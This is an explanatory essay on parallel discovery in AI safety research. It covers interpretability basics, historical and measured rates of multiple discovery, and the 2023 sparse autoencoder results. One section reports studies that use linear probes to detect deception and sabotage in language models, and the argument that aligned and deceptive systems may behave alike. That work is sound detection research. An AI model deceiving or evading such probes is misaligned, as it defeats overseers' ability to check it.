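# Parallel Discovery in AI Safety Research: Independent Researchers and Frontier Labs

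## How language models are studied from the inside, and by whom

Parallel discovery in AI safety research happens when two groups reach the same result at about the same time. One group works at a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The other is made up of students, academics or independent researchers, who sometimes publish months before the lab does. One group may have been able to spend its time on something else, since the other would have reached the result anyway. Or the two may not have been working independently, because both had read the same earlier paper or one had talked to the other.

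AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from aims that their developers never intended. Many of its parallel results come from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. Developers design the training process but not the mechanisms the network learns, so they usually can't explain how it works. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) propose a practical test for understanding a network's decisions. Researchers pass it when their knowledge of the network's mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal.

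### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Interpretability researchers took much of their vocabulary for describing transformers from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which this account follows.

The model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned during training, in a step called embedding. From then on, the model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. This vector has a few hundred numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

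Alternating attention and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers then update the stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. At any point, the stream is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added. Some components seem to delete earlier information, which they can do only by adding its negative.

Attention moves information from one position in the text to another. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the stream $x_j$ at each position by a matrix to get a value vector, $v_j = W_V x_j$. For each position $i$, it then computes a weighted sum of these vectors, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, where it gets the weight $A_{ij}$ by comparing the streams at the two positions. It multiplies $r_i$ by another matrix, $W_O$, and adds the product to the stream at position $i$.

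An MLP layer processes each position separately. It expands the stream vector into a longer list of numbers, called neurons, applies a simple non-linear function to each, and shrinks the list back to the vector's original size. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, with higher scores for more probable next tokens. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

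Nelson Elhage and his many co-authors came to understand transformers by studying simplified versions. Neel Nanda, the second author, appears in several roles in this history. A transformer with no layers can only use the present token to predict the next, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". A transformer with two attention layers can form an induction head, which continues a repeated pattern. Given the sequence ABABA, the induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier A and raises the score of B.

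### Activations, directions and superposition

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on a particular input, while its weights are numbers fixed by training that stay the same across inputs. A list of $n$ activations is a point in $n$-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector in that space along which some property of the input or output varies. In the standard example, which uses vectors for single words, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if one direction represented gender and another royalty.

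A feature is a property that the network represents, and researchers usually assume that it corresponds to a direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activation vector as a sum of features. If two features are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$ and directions $W_1$ and $W_2$, the vector is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. They admit that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily, and the field still has no satisfactory definition.

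Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by using overlapping directions. A small calculation shows how that is possible. Suppose a layer has two numbers in which to store three features. Space the three directions evenly around a circle:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A is present, with strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0). A feature's score is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the activation vector and that feature's direction. A scores 1, while B and C score −0.5 each. Replacing negative scores with zero, an operation called the ReLU that many networks already use, gives 1, 0, 0, which are the correct strengths of the three features.

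When A and B are both present, the vector becomes (0.5, 0.87), and each scores 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are present, the vectors cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. The trick is therefore useful only if features rarely occur together. If each one occurs on one input in twenty, independently of the others, A is alone on about 90% of the inputs where it occurs.

Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data and saw this happen. When features were almost always present, a network with two dimensions stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When features were rare, it also stored extra ones, at overlapping angles. Three equal features in two dimensions formed the triangle above, each with two thirds of a dimension by the team's measure, and five formed a pentagon. The team thought the geometry might be partly a quirk of the toy model. Two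 years later, a member of the same Anthropic group wrote in *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the superposition hypothesis may well be false and still be useful.

If the superposition hypothesis is roughly true, a single neuron will respond to several unrelated things, so looking at neurons one by one won't work. Researchers often see such neurons. Sparse autoencoders address this problem by rewriting an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

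### Linear probes, and why safety researchers want them

A researcher who already knows which property to look for can use a simpler tool, the linear probe, which is a classifier trained on a model's activations to detect that property. The researcher collects labeled texts (true or false, say), runs them through the model, records the activation vector $h$ at some layer, and fits a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for one label and negative for the other. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage and unspoken deception, uses almost exactly this method at six layers between 30% and 90% of the way up the model.

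Studying models from the inside could help with safety because a system that has the aims its developers wanted may produce the same text as one that has learned that good behaviour gets it through testing. Nanda made this case in early 2023 on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk research. He said it will plausibly be hard to tell aligned systems from deceptive ones, and that he would rather live in a world where people understand what is going on inside. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring for signs of dangerous cognition among the field's goals, along with extracting latent knowledge, meaning things that a model represents but may not report.

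In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate deceptive from non-deceptive arguments that Llama and Qwen models, ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (weights), had written about factual questions. The probes did no better than chance on the 1.5-billion-parameter models. They reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion, and passed 90% on versions trained to reason at length. The team also found many directions that encode deception, from 20 in one model to nearly 100 in others, by repeatedly finding a direction, removing it and searching again.

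I wouldn't call that probe a lie detector. As Sharkey and colleagues explain, a probe shows only that a direction in the activations correlates with a property, not that the model uses that direction. Activation vectors have so many dimensions that a probe can easily pick up a coincidental pattern in the training texts. Sharkey and colleagues advise testing a probe on data that differ from its training data, and then changing the activations to see whether the output changes.

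### Small models and open weights

None of this requires the newest model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, and whoever has the parameters can record and alter every activation. The most capable models at the labs are mostly closed, and an outsider who can only exchange text with one of them can't train a probe on it. But the labs' own interpretability teams often work on tiny models as well. Elhage and Nanda's paper studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs at all. Several of the experiments that Anthropic described in April 2024 ran on a four-layer transformer. The same notes recommended to their readers work by an outside group on a six-layer Pythia model with 70 million parameters. (Pythia is a family of open models from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.)

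Findings from small models sometimes carry over to larger ones. Nanda told AXRP that induction heads, first found in two-layer models, turned up in every transformer his group had looked at, up to about 13 billion parameters. In the deception-probe work, by contrast, a 1.5-billion-parameter model did not show the effect that a larger one did. Sharkey and colleagues worry that relying on toy models will reward methods that fail in the settings that matter for safety, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, still describes its methods as largely limited to small or simplified models. Small models do give outsiders real problems that are inexpensive to study, but the labs work on those problems too, which is one reason to expect both groups to make the same discoveries.

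### Who does the work

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared in print in a series of articles on image models that he and colleagues at OpenAI published from March 2020. Several of them then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that the field had perhaps 50 full-time positions, 17 of them on its own interpretability team. The field has grown since, but it was about the size of a university department when several well-known parallel results appeared. Google DeepMind has a language-model interpretability team, which Nanda joined in 2023. The labs also employ alignment researchers, who try to get models to pursue intended aims and often study behaviour more than internals.

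University groups were studying neural networks from the inside before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces a community in natural language processing that was probing neural networks for grammar by 2016 and had its own workshop by 2018. In their account, safety-minded researchers later came from outside the field and repeated much of this work, and they quote academics complaining that the newcomers "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing tools. Saphra and Wiegreffe both belong to the older community, and much of their evidence consists of social-media posts, so readers might discount the tone, but they can check the dated papers cited. When a lab and an independent researcher make the same discovery in parallel, both may be repeating the work of an academic whom neither had read.

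MATS, formerly SERI MATS, is a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors. Its recruiting page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, reports 631 participants since late 2021 and more than 220 papers. The page also credits fellows with having "helped develop" sparse autoencoders, emergent misalignment and the analysis of glitch tokens, among other topics, though "helped" could mean a large or small contribution. For the cohort that began on September 28, 2026, MATS offered $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing, and it welcomed technical applicants with no experience in machine learning. Mentors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, among others.

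MATS scholars are only partly outsiders to the labs. Nina Panickssery did her 2023 fellowship under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, published a paper on steering a model by adding vectors to its activations, and then joined Anthropic. Nanda went from Anthropic to independent research to DeepMind. In a field this small, the labels "lab" and "independent" are often temporary, so anyone claiming that two discoveries were independent has to check who was talking to whom.

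Some researchers work further from the frontier labs. *Caught in the Act* lists researchers at a Barcelona institute and at a community college in Arkansas among its first authors. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), on whether deception probes work on data unlike their training data, came out of AI Safety Camp, a research programme that supplied the computing. Other researchers have no institutional affiliation and post under pseudonyms.

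### Where they publish

Academics mostly post papers on arXiv, which hosts them before peer review and dates each version, and then submit them to conferences. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes long, dated web articles on its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Independent safety researchers have tended to use LessWrong, a public forum, and the Alignment Forum, a related site for more technical posts. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 most mechanistic interpretability research appeared on such forums, in Discord and Slack groups or at invitation-only workshops, and rarely on arXiv.

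Some of the delay in publishing was deliberate. Part of the alignment community argued against publishing at all, on the grounds that understanding models better would help people build more powerful ones. Nanda told the AXRP podcast that this was his strongest guess at how his own work could do harm. A paper can therefore appear after people in the right Slack channel already know its result.

These outlets vary just as much in formality. Anthropic asked readers of its April 2024 notes to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. A forum post may contain a complete experiment with code or only a paragraph of speculation, and a later paper may report the same finding with much more evidence. Deciding who was first requires deciding which of these counts as publication, and that choice can change the lead time by months.

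## Multiple discovery: the theory and the measured rates

Historians and sociologists of science argued about parallel discovery for decades before AI safety existed as a field. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton introduced the term "multiple" for a discovery that two or more people or teams make separately, and "singleton" for a discovery that only one makes. He counted a result as a multiple even when the discoveries were years apart, provided that the later discoverer hadn't known about the earlier discovery.

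Since at least 1922, people have cited multiple discovery as evidence that discoveries occur when conditions are ready for them, regardless of who makes them. Measurements of how often multiple discovery occurs came much later, and they support that view for some discoveries but not for most.

### From a list to a theory

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", which listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently. The list suggested that inventions are inevitable. Nearly every list of this kind includes calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace), and the telephone (Bell and Gray).

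Merton took up the subject in a 1961 paper, "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery", and in a longer 1963 paper, "Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science". In the second, he wrote that people had repeatedly come up with the idea of multiple discovery itself. Macaulay, Comte, Engels and the editorial writers of the London *Times* had all done so during the previous century or so, and Francis Bacon had set down some of the idea's main ingredients about 350 years before Merton's paper. Merton complained that people noticed the phenomenon and sometimes compiled a short list of examples, but nobody had built on the idea.

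His own argument went further than the lists did. Put as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. Scientists work from a common stock of knowledge, with common methods, so their results depend less on any one person's wit than they seem to.
2. Once that stock contains what a problem requires, and enough capable people turn their attention to the problem, somebody will almost certainly solve it.
3. If enough people are working on a problem to make a solution almost certain, more than one of them will often find it.
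4. Where history records only one discoverer, the others usually stopped when they learned that someone had got there first.

Merton concluded in his 1961 paper that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on his work. Singletons, rather than multiples, therefore needed a special explanation, and in premise 4 he explained them as forestalled multiples.

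For premise 3, Merton had a collection of 264 multiples. Later writers usually quote a breakdown of 179 doublets (two discoverers), 51 triplets, 17 quadruplets and 17 with five or more. The collection shows that multiples aren't freak events, but it can't show how common they are because Merton didn't collect singletons.

Premise 4 is the weak one. Merton supported it partly by observing that scientists hide early work and rush half-finished papers into print to establish a claim. The historian John Hedley Brooke counted this among Merton's more plausible arguments. But this behaviour only shows that scientists believe rivals are close behind them, and they could be wrong.

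The case of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English chemist and physicist, is better evidence. He left much of his work unpublished, and after his death it emerged that other people had independently made many of the same discoveries. Because his discoveries were unpublished, they couldn't have led anyone to give up a project, so his notebooks are close to an experiment in what happens when the first discovery has no effect on anyone. A fair test would need more than the word "many". It would count everything in the notebooks, including whatever nobody else found.

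Merton wrote in 1963 that a multiple discovery proves that if one of its discoverers had failed, another would have succeeded, but that this inevitability holds only under conditions nobody had properly identified. Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so they can't say how many scientists, of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely within a given period. He used this argument against officials who wanted to save money by cutting duplicated research. If a funder gives one grant for a hard problem instead of several, he wrote, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable".

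Merton also argued that the extra discoverers in a multiple are useful. A published finding can have no effect until someone else makes it again, and a finding that several people announce is more likely to be heard. Independent discovery also helps confirm a result, although Merton noted that scientists have occasionally made the same error independently. His theory still left room for genius. He thought other people would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken many lesser scientists to make them all.

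### Getting multiples from luck

The usual explanation of multiples is that the time was ripe, but the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that luck alone can produce them. In his example, 1,000 blindfolded people each grab an apple at random from a tree that holds 1,000. Some apples are grabbed by one person, others by two or three, and many by no one. The chance that nobody grabs a particular apple is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37%.

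The same reasoning works for discoveries. Suppose that $n$ people each have a small probability $p$ of making a particular discovery, and that their attempts don't affect one another. The number who succeed then follows, very nearly, a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu = np$:

$$P(k) = \frac{\mu^k e^{-\mu}}{k!}$$

$P(k)$ is the probability that exactly $k$ people make the discovery. Price set the mean at 1, as in the orchard. The table compares the resulting predictions with Merton's collection.

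| Discoverers | Share of possible discoveries | Expected among 264 multiples | Merton's multiples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | | |
| One | 37% | | |
| Two | 18% | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 6% | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 1.5% | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 0.4% | 4 | 17 |

The model matches Merton's collection fairly well for discoveries with two, three and four discoverers, considering that it has one adjustable number and includes no historical information. But the collection has far more discoveries with five or more discoverers than the model predicts. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed the chance account further from the late 1970s and eventually assembled 1,434 multiples.

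The chance account and the "ripe time" account disagree about how many possible discoveries nobody makes. On the "ripe time" account, someone makes a discovery when its time is ripe, so the top row of the table should be almost empty. That would require a much larger mean. With an average of five successes per discovery, fewer than 1% of possible discoveries would go unmade, and about 97% of those made would be multiples. With an average of one, multiples are still common (42% of the discoveries made), but more than a third of possible discoveries never happen. A long list of multiples is therefore compatible with many possible discoveries going unmade.

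In Price's orchard, when a scientist has made a discovery, the number of other people who make it still has a mean of 1. There is a 63% chance that at least one other person makes it.

The top two rows are extrapolated, though, because nobody can list the discoveries that no one made and the collections leave out singletons. Simulations that add complications, such as scientists telling each other about successes and failures, yield the same spread of doublets and triplets as the simple model, but they differ from one another in how many possible discoveries nobody makes.

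### What the lists get wrong

The chance model and the ripe-time story both assume that the people on the list made the same discovery. Thomas Kuhn examined one of the best-known cases in a 1959 essay on the conservation of energy. Four European scientists, Mayer, Joule, Colding and Helmholtz, announced the principle between 1842 and 1847, and Kuhn counted a dozen who had grasped at least a large part of it. He found that hardly any two of them had said the same thing. One was interested in engines, another in the body heat of animals. Between them they had produced most of the pieces from which physicists soon put together the principle, and later readers, who already knew the principle, recognised it in all of their work.

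In 1966 the economist Jacob Schmookler made a related objection to lists of inventions, that one label can cover things that differ in ways that matter. (Roughly) Daily (2025), a blog, cites the integrated circuits that Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce patented in 1959 as a parallel invention. But Kilby joined the parts of his circuit with fine gold wires, whereas Noyce laid the connections down as metal on the chip, which made the circuit practical to manufacture. Whether the two circuits count as one invention or two depends on whether one cares about the idea or the product.

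Another economist, Don Patinkin, proposed a stricter rule in 1983. Under it, a person gets credit for a discovery only if it was the central message of their work, not a remark they never developed. Patinkin was thinking of economists who had supposedly anticipated Keynes, and by his rule most of them hadn't.

A list of multiples, however long, shows only that multiples are possible. To show that they are common, the compiler also has to report how many discoveries were searched to find them. The economist Clancy starts from this problem in *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of the research. Ogburn and Thomas picked famous inventions, and fame attracts both rivals and historians. A list of parallel results in AI safety also lacks the total number of discoveries searched, so it can't yield a rate, however many cases it contains.

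Fast communication also lowers the count of multiple discoveries. The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner argued in 1983 that the orchard model wrongly assumes people keep pursuing a discovery after someone has made it. When news travels fast, the first discovery stops the others, and a result that three people would have found independently in 1700 is recorded as a single discovery. Clancy's review includes evidence on the size of this effect. For many years the US patent office kept applications secret until it granted them. After it began publishing them at 18 months, the number of later applications whose claims collided with a pending one fell by 5–15%. So some inventors had been duplicating work because they couldn't see it, but most of the collisions continued after they could.

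*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) tried to test Merton's theory at scale, with mixed results. It compared Merton's collection of multiples, Simonton's, a set of 880 among protein structures, and a new set of 624 from citation records. In all four, too many discoveries had a large number of discoverers to fit a Poisson distribution, the same excess as in the last row of the table. A single mean for every problem can't produce that excess, but it would appear if some problems attracted many more people than others.

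Li and colleagues still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, and here their evidence is thinner. They relied on the disruption index, a score calculated from citations to a paper:

$$D = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j + N_k}$$

$N_i$ is the number of later papers that cite this paper but none of its references, $N_j$ the number that cite both, and $N_k$ the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means that researchers now cite the paper instead of the work it built on. The team took 12,564 heavily cited papers with high scores and treated those that had displaced the same predecessor as versions of one discovery.

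Two papers can displace the same predecessor in different ways, and one may have drawn on the other. A sample of successful breakthroughs also gives no information about breakthroughs that nobody made. The index handles multiples poorly, as *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) pointed out in the same month. If one co-discoverer cites the other, later papers that cite both appear to build on older work, and the score drops sharply. A single missing citation can move a paper from −1 to 1.

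### How often it happens

Several researchers have tried to measure the rate in a defined population, which the lists did not do. The figures here come from Clancy's review of their results.

The oldest of the measured rates comes from a survey in spring 1966, when the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result. Of those who answered, 63% said it had happened at least once in their careers, which span many projects. Hagstrom also asked about their current research, and 1.2% said someone had already anticipated it. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, the chance over a whole project would be about 2.5%. That estimate depends on a guess about timing and on scientists' own judgement of whether a rival's result was the same as theirs, a judgement that Kuhn found unreliable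 in historians.

Hill and Stein had much better data, from structural biology. Researchers in that field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and they normally have to deposit each finished structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until publication. The deposits show when two teams had each completed the same work before either could read the other's. By this measure, 2.9% of proteins had more than one discoverer between 1999 and 2017. The study counts closely related proteins as the same, which raises the figure. But a team that heard about a rival and gave up before finishing leaves no deposit, so the archive doesn't include the forestalled multiples that Merton thought were everywhere.

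Painter and colleagues searched papers on evolutionary medicine from 2007 to 2011 for technical words new to the field, on the theory that a new word often marks an idea just borrowed from another field. They found 3,488 new words that came up again in at least one later year. In 197 cases, or 5.6%, more than one paper introduced the same word in the same year. Some of those cases must come from one author publishing twice, and Clancy thinks something like 2–3% is plausible after allowing for that.

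Bikard looked for pairs of papers that are repeatedly cited together inside one pair of brackets, because authors who cite papers this way probably regard them as sources for the same point. His algorithm found 10,927 such pairs among PubMed's 29.3 million biomedical papers. Many of the pairs had appeared back to back in the same issue of a journal, which is one way editors acknowledge a tie. These figures give a naive rate of 0.03% or 0.04%, but most papers never get enough citations for the algorithm to work on them, and nobody knows how many did. Clancy argues that the true rate is well below 3% as long as at least one paper in a hundred qualified. That threshold seems too low, because if exactly one in a hundred qualified, the pairs would amount to 3.7% of the qualifying papers. The share would have to be several times larger for the rate to be well below 3%.

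The lowest figure comes from patents. Until 2013, American law gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if another person had filed first. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office decided between them in a proceeding called an interference. There were 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014, equal to about 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from the corresponding years. This counts only disputes that reached a decision, so the true rate of simultaneous invention is surely higher, but it would have to be more than a hundred times higher to match the rate for proteins.

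These rates are evidence against the orchard model with a mean of 1, at least for ordinary science. If 2.9% of completed discoveries are multiples, the Poisson model implies a mean of about 0.06, which leaves roughly 94% of possible discoveries unmade in the period.

Clancy uses them to estimate a rediscovery rate, the chance per year that someone else publishes a given unpublished result. If a scientist drops a project and the chance of someone else publishing the result is 2–3% in each following year, the chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years is between 54% (0.97²⁰) and 67% (0.98²⁰). If 2–3% is instead the risk over a two-year project, the chance is between 74% and 82%. These figures assume that the yearly chance stays constant, but it may change. As researchers publish more on a subject, a gap might become easier to notice, or everyone might move on without filling it.

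Patent data provide a rough check over a longer period. Of 1.4 million patents granted between 1999 and 2007, examiners later used about 14% to reject someone else's application as not new. Many of those rejections concerned only part of the application, and allowing for that, Clancy puts reinvention at no more than 8% over ten years, or 0.8% a year. He hesitates to put much weight on this estimate. It leaves out would-be reinventors who searched the records and dropped the idea, and it includes people who knowingly copied a patent and hoped the examiner wouldn't notice.

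### Important work has more duplicates

An average over all of science can hide big differences between problems. Hill and Stein tested this by estimating how important each protein would look to a researcher who hadn't started on it. To do this, they predicted a paper's citations from facts available beforehand, such as how much others had already written about the protein and whether it occurs in humans. Many more teams worked on the more promising proteins. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

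Cruder measures show the same pattern. Papers on proteins with several discoverers averaged 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for papers on other proteins. Hagstrom's highly cited scientists were more likely than others to report that a rival had beaten them at some point, even after allowing for how much they published. Valuable patents were also more likely to block a later application. Later citations are weaker evidence than Hill and Stein's predictions, because a race between two teams may itself draw attention to a result.

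This largely reconciles the famous lists of multiple discoveries with the tiny measured rates. Suppose that one problem in a thousand attracts enough people to produce two successes on average, while every other problem averages 0.03. About 3% of discoveries would then be multiples, and more than half of those multiples would come from the one-in-a-thousand problems. Merton's picture would be about right for those problems but badly wrong for the rest, and a list of famous discoveries would come mostly from the problems where he was right.

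Clancy reaches a similar conclusion. If an idea has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, the chance that it is still missing after 20 years is 12%. The 10% is his illustration, and nobody has directly measured a rediscovery rate for important ideas. He thinks the fragile discoveries are the ones whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people were looking for them.

### When scientists can't read each other

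Two periods in the twentieth century offer a closer test of what happens when other researchers can't access the first discovery. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and scientists on opposing sides stopped meeting at international conferences. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose study Clancy also describes, found that the share of citations going to the other side's work fell by 85%. They also found that before 1914, the title of an American paper was about as similar to the closest titles from Germany and its allies as to the closest American ones. With each year of the war, American titles became less similar to those from the other side.

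The two sides' research diverged, whereas one might expect both to have continued toward the same results if discoveries came when they were due. However, titles reveal topics, not findings. The warring countries also urgently wanted different things from their scientists, so isolation may not have caused all of the divergence.

Borjas and Doran describe areas of mathematics in which Soviet researchers moved far ahead during the Cold War because of particular people, such as Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold. American mathematicians worked much less in those areas than the size of their profession would suggest. When contact resumed, Persi Diaconis of Harvard took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet mathematician. Diaconis had already asked everyone in America who might have known the answer, but Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

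Yet the arrival of Soviet mathematics had little effect on the total number of American papers or their citations. Perhaps the most important results had already crossed the Iron Curtain, or perhaps Americans had found them independently. Clancy would like someone to look for American equivalents of the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West. That would be a good test of Merton's theory, but apparently nobody has done it.

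### Machine learning

No one seems to have measured the rate of duplicated work in machine learning. *Position* (2024), a paper that urges researchers to publish negative results, claims that researchers are bound to work on the same problems and reach similar conclusions, even within narrow specialities. It cites the growth in AI publications to almost 500,000 by the end of 2021, more than double the 2010 figure. This growth is a reason to expect duplication but doesn't measure it, and more papers may also mean more separate questions.

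The rate of parallel discovery in AI safety could be higher or lower than for proteins. Many projects take only months and use models and code that anyone can download, so several groups can start on a promising idea as soon as they read about it. But researchers post papers online as soon as they finish them, and a team that sees its idea appear elsewhere can drop the project or turn it into something else. The field has no archive of confidential deposits to record abandoned projects, so a count from published papers would be too low.

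Mechanistic interpretability was still so small in early 2024 that the average question can't have had many people working on it, though the few questions that everyone had read about may have had a dozen.

### The three tests

A parallel result is evidence that a discovery would have been made anyway only if the two results were the same, close in time and independent. Some of the most famous multiple discoveries in the history of science fail at least one of these three conditions.

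To judge whether two works reached the same result, one should follow Patinkin and compare their main claims, rather than one team's main claim with a passing remark by the other. A practical test is whether later researchers could have used either work in place of the other. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each showed that no mechanical procedure can decide every question of a certain kind in logic. Church defined "mechanical procedure" with a notation for functions, and Turing with an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Turing added an appendix proving that the two definitions pick out the same functions, so here the equivalence is a theorem. Most pairs of machine learning papers share a claim but differ in model size or strength of evidence, and the best one can do is say which parts match.

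Lead time is the interval between the first public appearance of a result from one side and its first public appearance from the other. The choice of dates can change which side is ahead. Newton worked out his version of the calculus in the mid-1660s, about a decade before Leibniz, but Leibniz published in 1684 and Newton didn't publish a full account until 1704. Public dates are better for measuring lead time because outsiders can check them, and because only a public result can stop someone else from continuing.

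The date of an arXiv posting is easy to find. *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017), an FAQ about the site, describes a posting there as a date-stamped claim to priority that the community accepts. Forum posts are harder to judge. It seems fair to count one if it states the result and gives some evidence that readers could check, and to report vaguer hints separately, with their own dates.

There is no natural cut-off for how close together two results must appear to count as a multiple discovery. *The survival of scientific stylization* (2023), which used pairs of twin papers to test measures of scientific work, required both to have come out in the same year. Some journals, including *eLife* and those of PLOS, have policies that protect authors when a competitor publishes first. It is more useful to compare the gap between the two papers with how long the later team's work took. If the gap is shorter,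 the later team started before it could have read the earlier result. If the gap is longer, the team could have read the result before starting, and whether its discovery was independent depends almost entirely on whether it did.

Two discoveries are independent only if neither side depended on the other, whether through a paper, a talk, a shared draft or a colleague who moved. The double helix fails this test because James Watson and Francis Crick relied considerably on data from Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling. Watson and Crick published their model of DNA in *Nature* on 25 April 1953, and the same issue carried a paper by Franklin and Gosling with X-ray evidence for a helix, so the lead time was zero. But before they built the model, Watson had seen one of Franklin and Gosling's X-ray photographs and Crick had read a report containing Franklin's measurements, both without her knowledge.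 Li and colleagues nevertheless count Franklin and Gosling as having proposed the double helix independently.

Discoverers' own accounts are evidence on this point, but they are not conclusive. Merton had a rule of thumb that when a biographer says a scientist cared nothing for priority, the book will probably describe a priority dispute a few pages later. One of his examples was a book that quotes the surgeon Harvey Cushing calling his fellow surgeon William Halsted indifferent to such matters. Some twenty pages later, it prints a letter in which Halsted claimed to have anticipated another man's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic by about six years. Denials of influence call for the same caution, and often the only ways to check them are acknowledgements, dates and who was working with whom.

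Two discoverers can pass all three tests and still have a shared cause, which is an earlier publication, question or tool that prompted both of them. In the standard example, Darwin and Wallace both said that Thomas Malthus's essay on population, which argued that people multiply faster than their food supply, had led them to natural selection. Darwin read it in 1838, and Wallace remembered it 20 years later during a fever. Church and Turing also had a shared cause, since both were answering a question that David Hilbert had posed and building on Kurt Gödel's results of 1931.

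A shared cause doesn't make two discoverers any less independent of each other, but it changes what their agreement is evidence for. Darwin and Wallace had both travelled widely and read Malthus, so their agreement suggests that a naturalist with that background had a fair chance of arriving at natural selection. It is much weaker evidence about what naturalists would have done if Malthus had never written his essay.

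## Sparse autoencoders in 2023: how independent were the two teams?

On 15 September, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a simple extra network, could split a language model's activations into directions that people could interpret. On 4 October, 19 days later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported much the same result for a different model in *Towards Monosemanticity*, also using an SAE. Cunningham's team worked with EleutherAI, MATS and two small British safety groups, while Bricken's team was at Anthropic.

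The results were clearly similar and close in time. It is harder to tell whether they were independent, because both teams knew the same report from nine months earlier, and Bricken had commented on it before it came out.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train an SAE to recover the overlapping directions that the superposition hypothesis predicts and to identify the few that are active on a given input.

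An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes one coefficient for each entry in the dictionary:

$$c = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$$

Each row of the matrix $W_e$ scores the vector much as a linear probe would, and the ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. The decoder multiplies each coefficient $c_i$ by its entry's direction $d_i$ and adds up the results to rebuild the vector:

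$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i c_i d_i$$

To train the SAE, researchers run the language model over a lot of text, save the activation vectors from one layer, and adjust the SAE's weights and constants to minimise

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i c_i$$

The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The L1 penalty is the sum of the coefficients multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, and it discourages using many entries at once. Every direction must keep a length of one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by doubling a direction's length and halving its coefficient.

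The training data is unlabeled. After training, researchers read the texts on which an entry has a high coefficient and try to identify what those texts have in common.

Older methods for finding directions, such as principal component analysis (PCA), find at most as many directions as the activation vector has numbers. If the layer represents more features than that, these methods miss some or merge them. An SAE's dictionary can be any size, so researchers usually make it larger than the activation vector. But with a larger dictionary there are many ways to write the same vector, and the L1 penalty determines which one the SAE uses.

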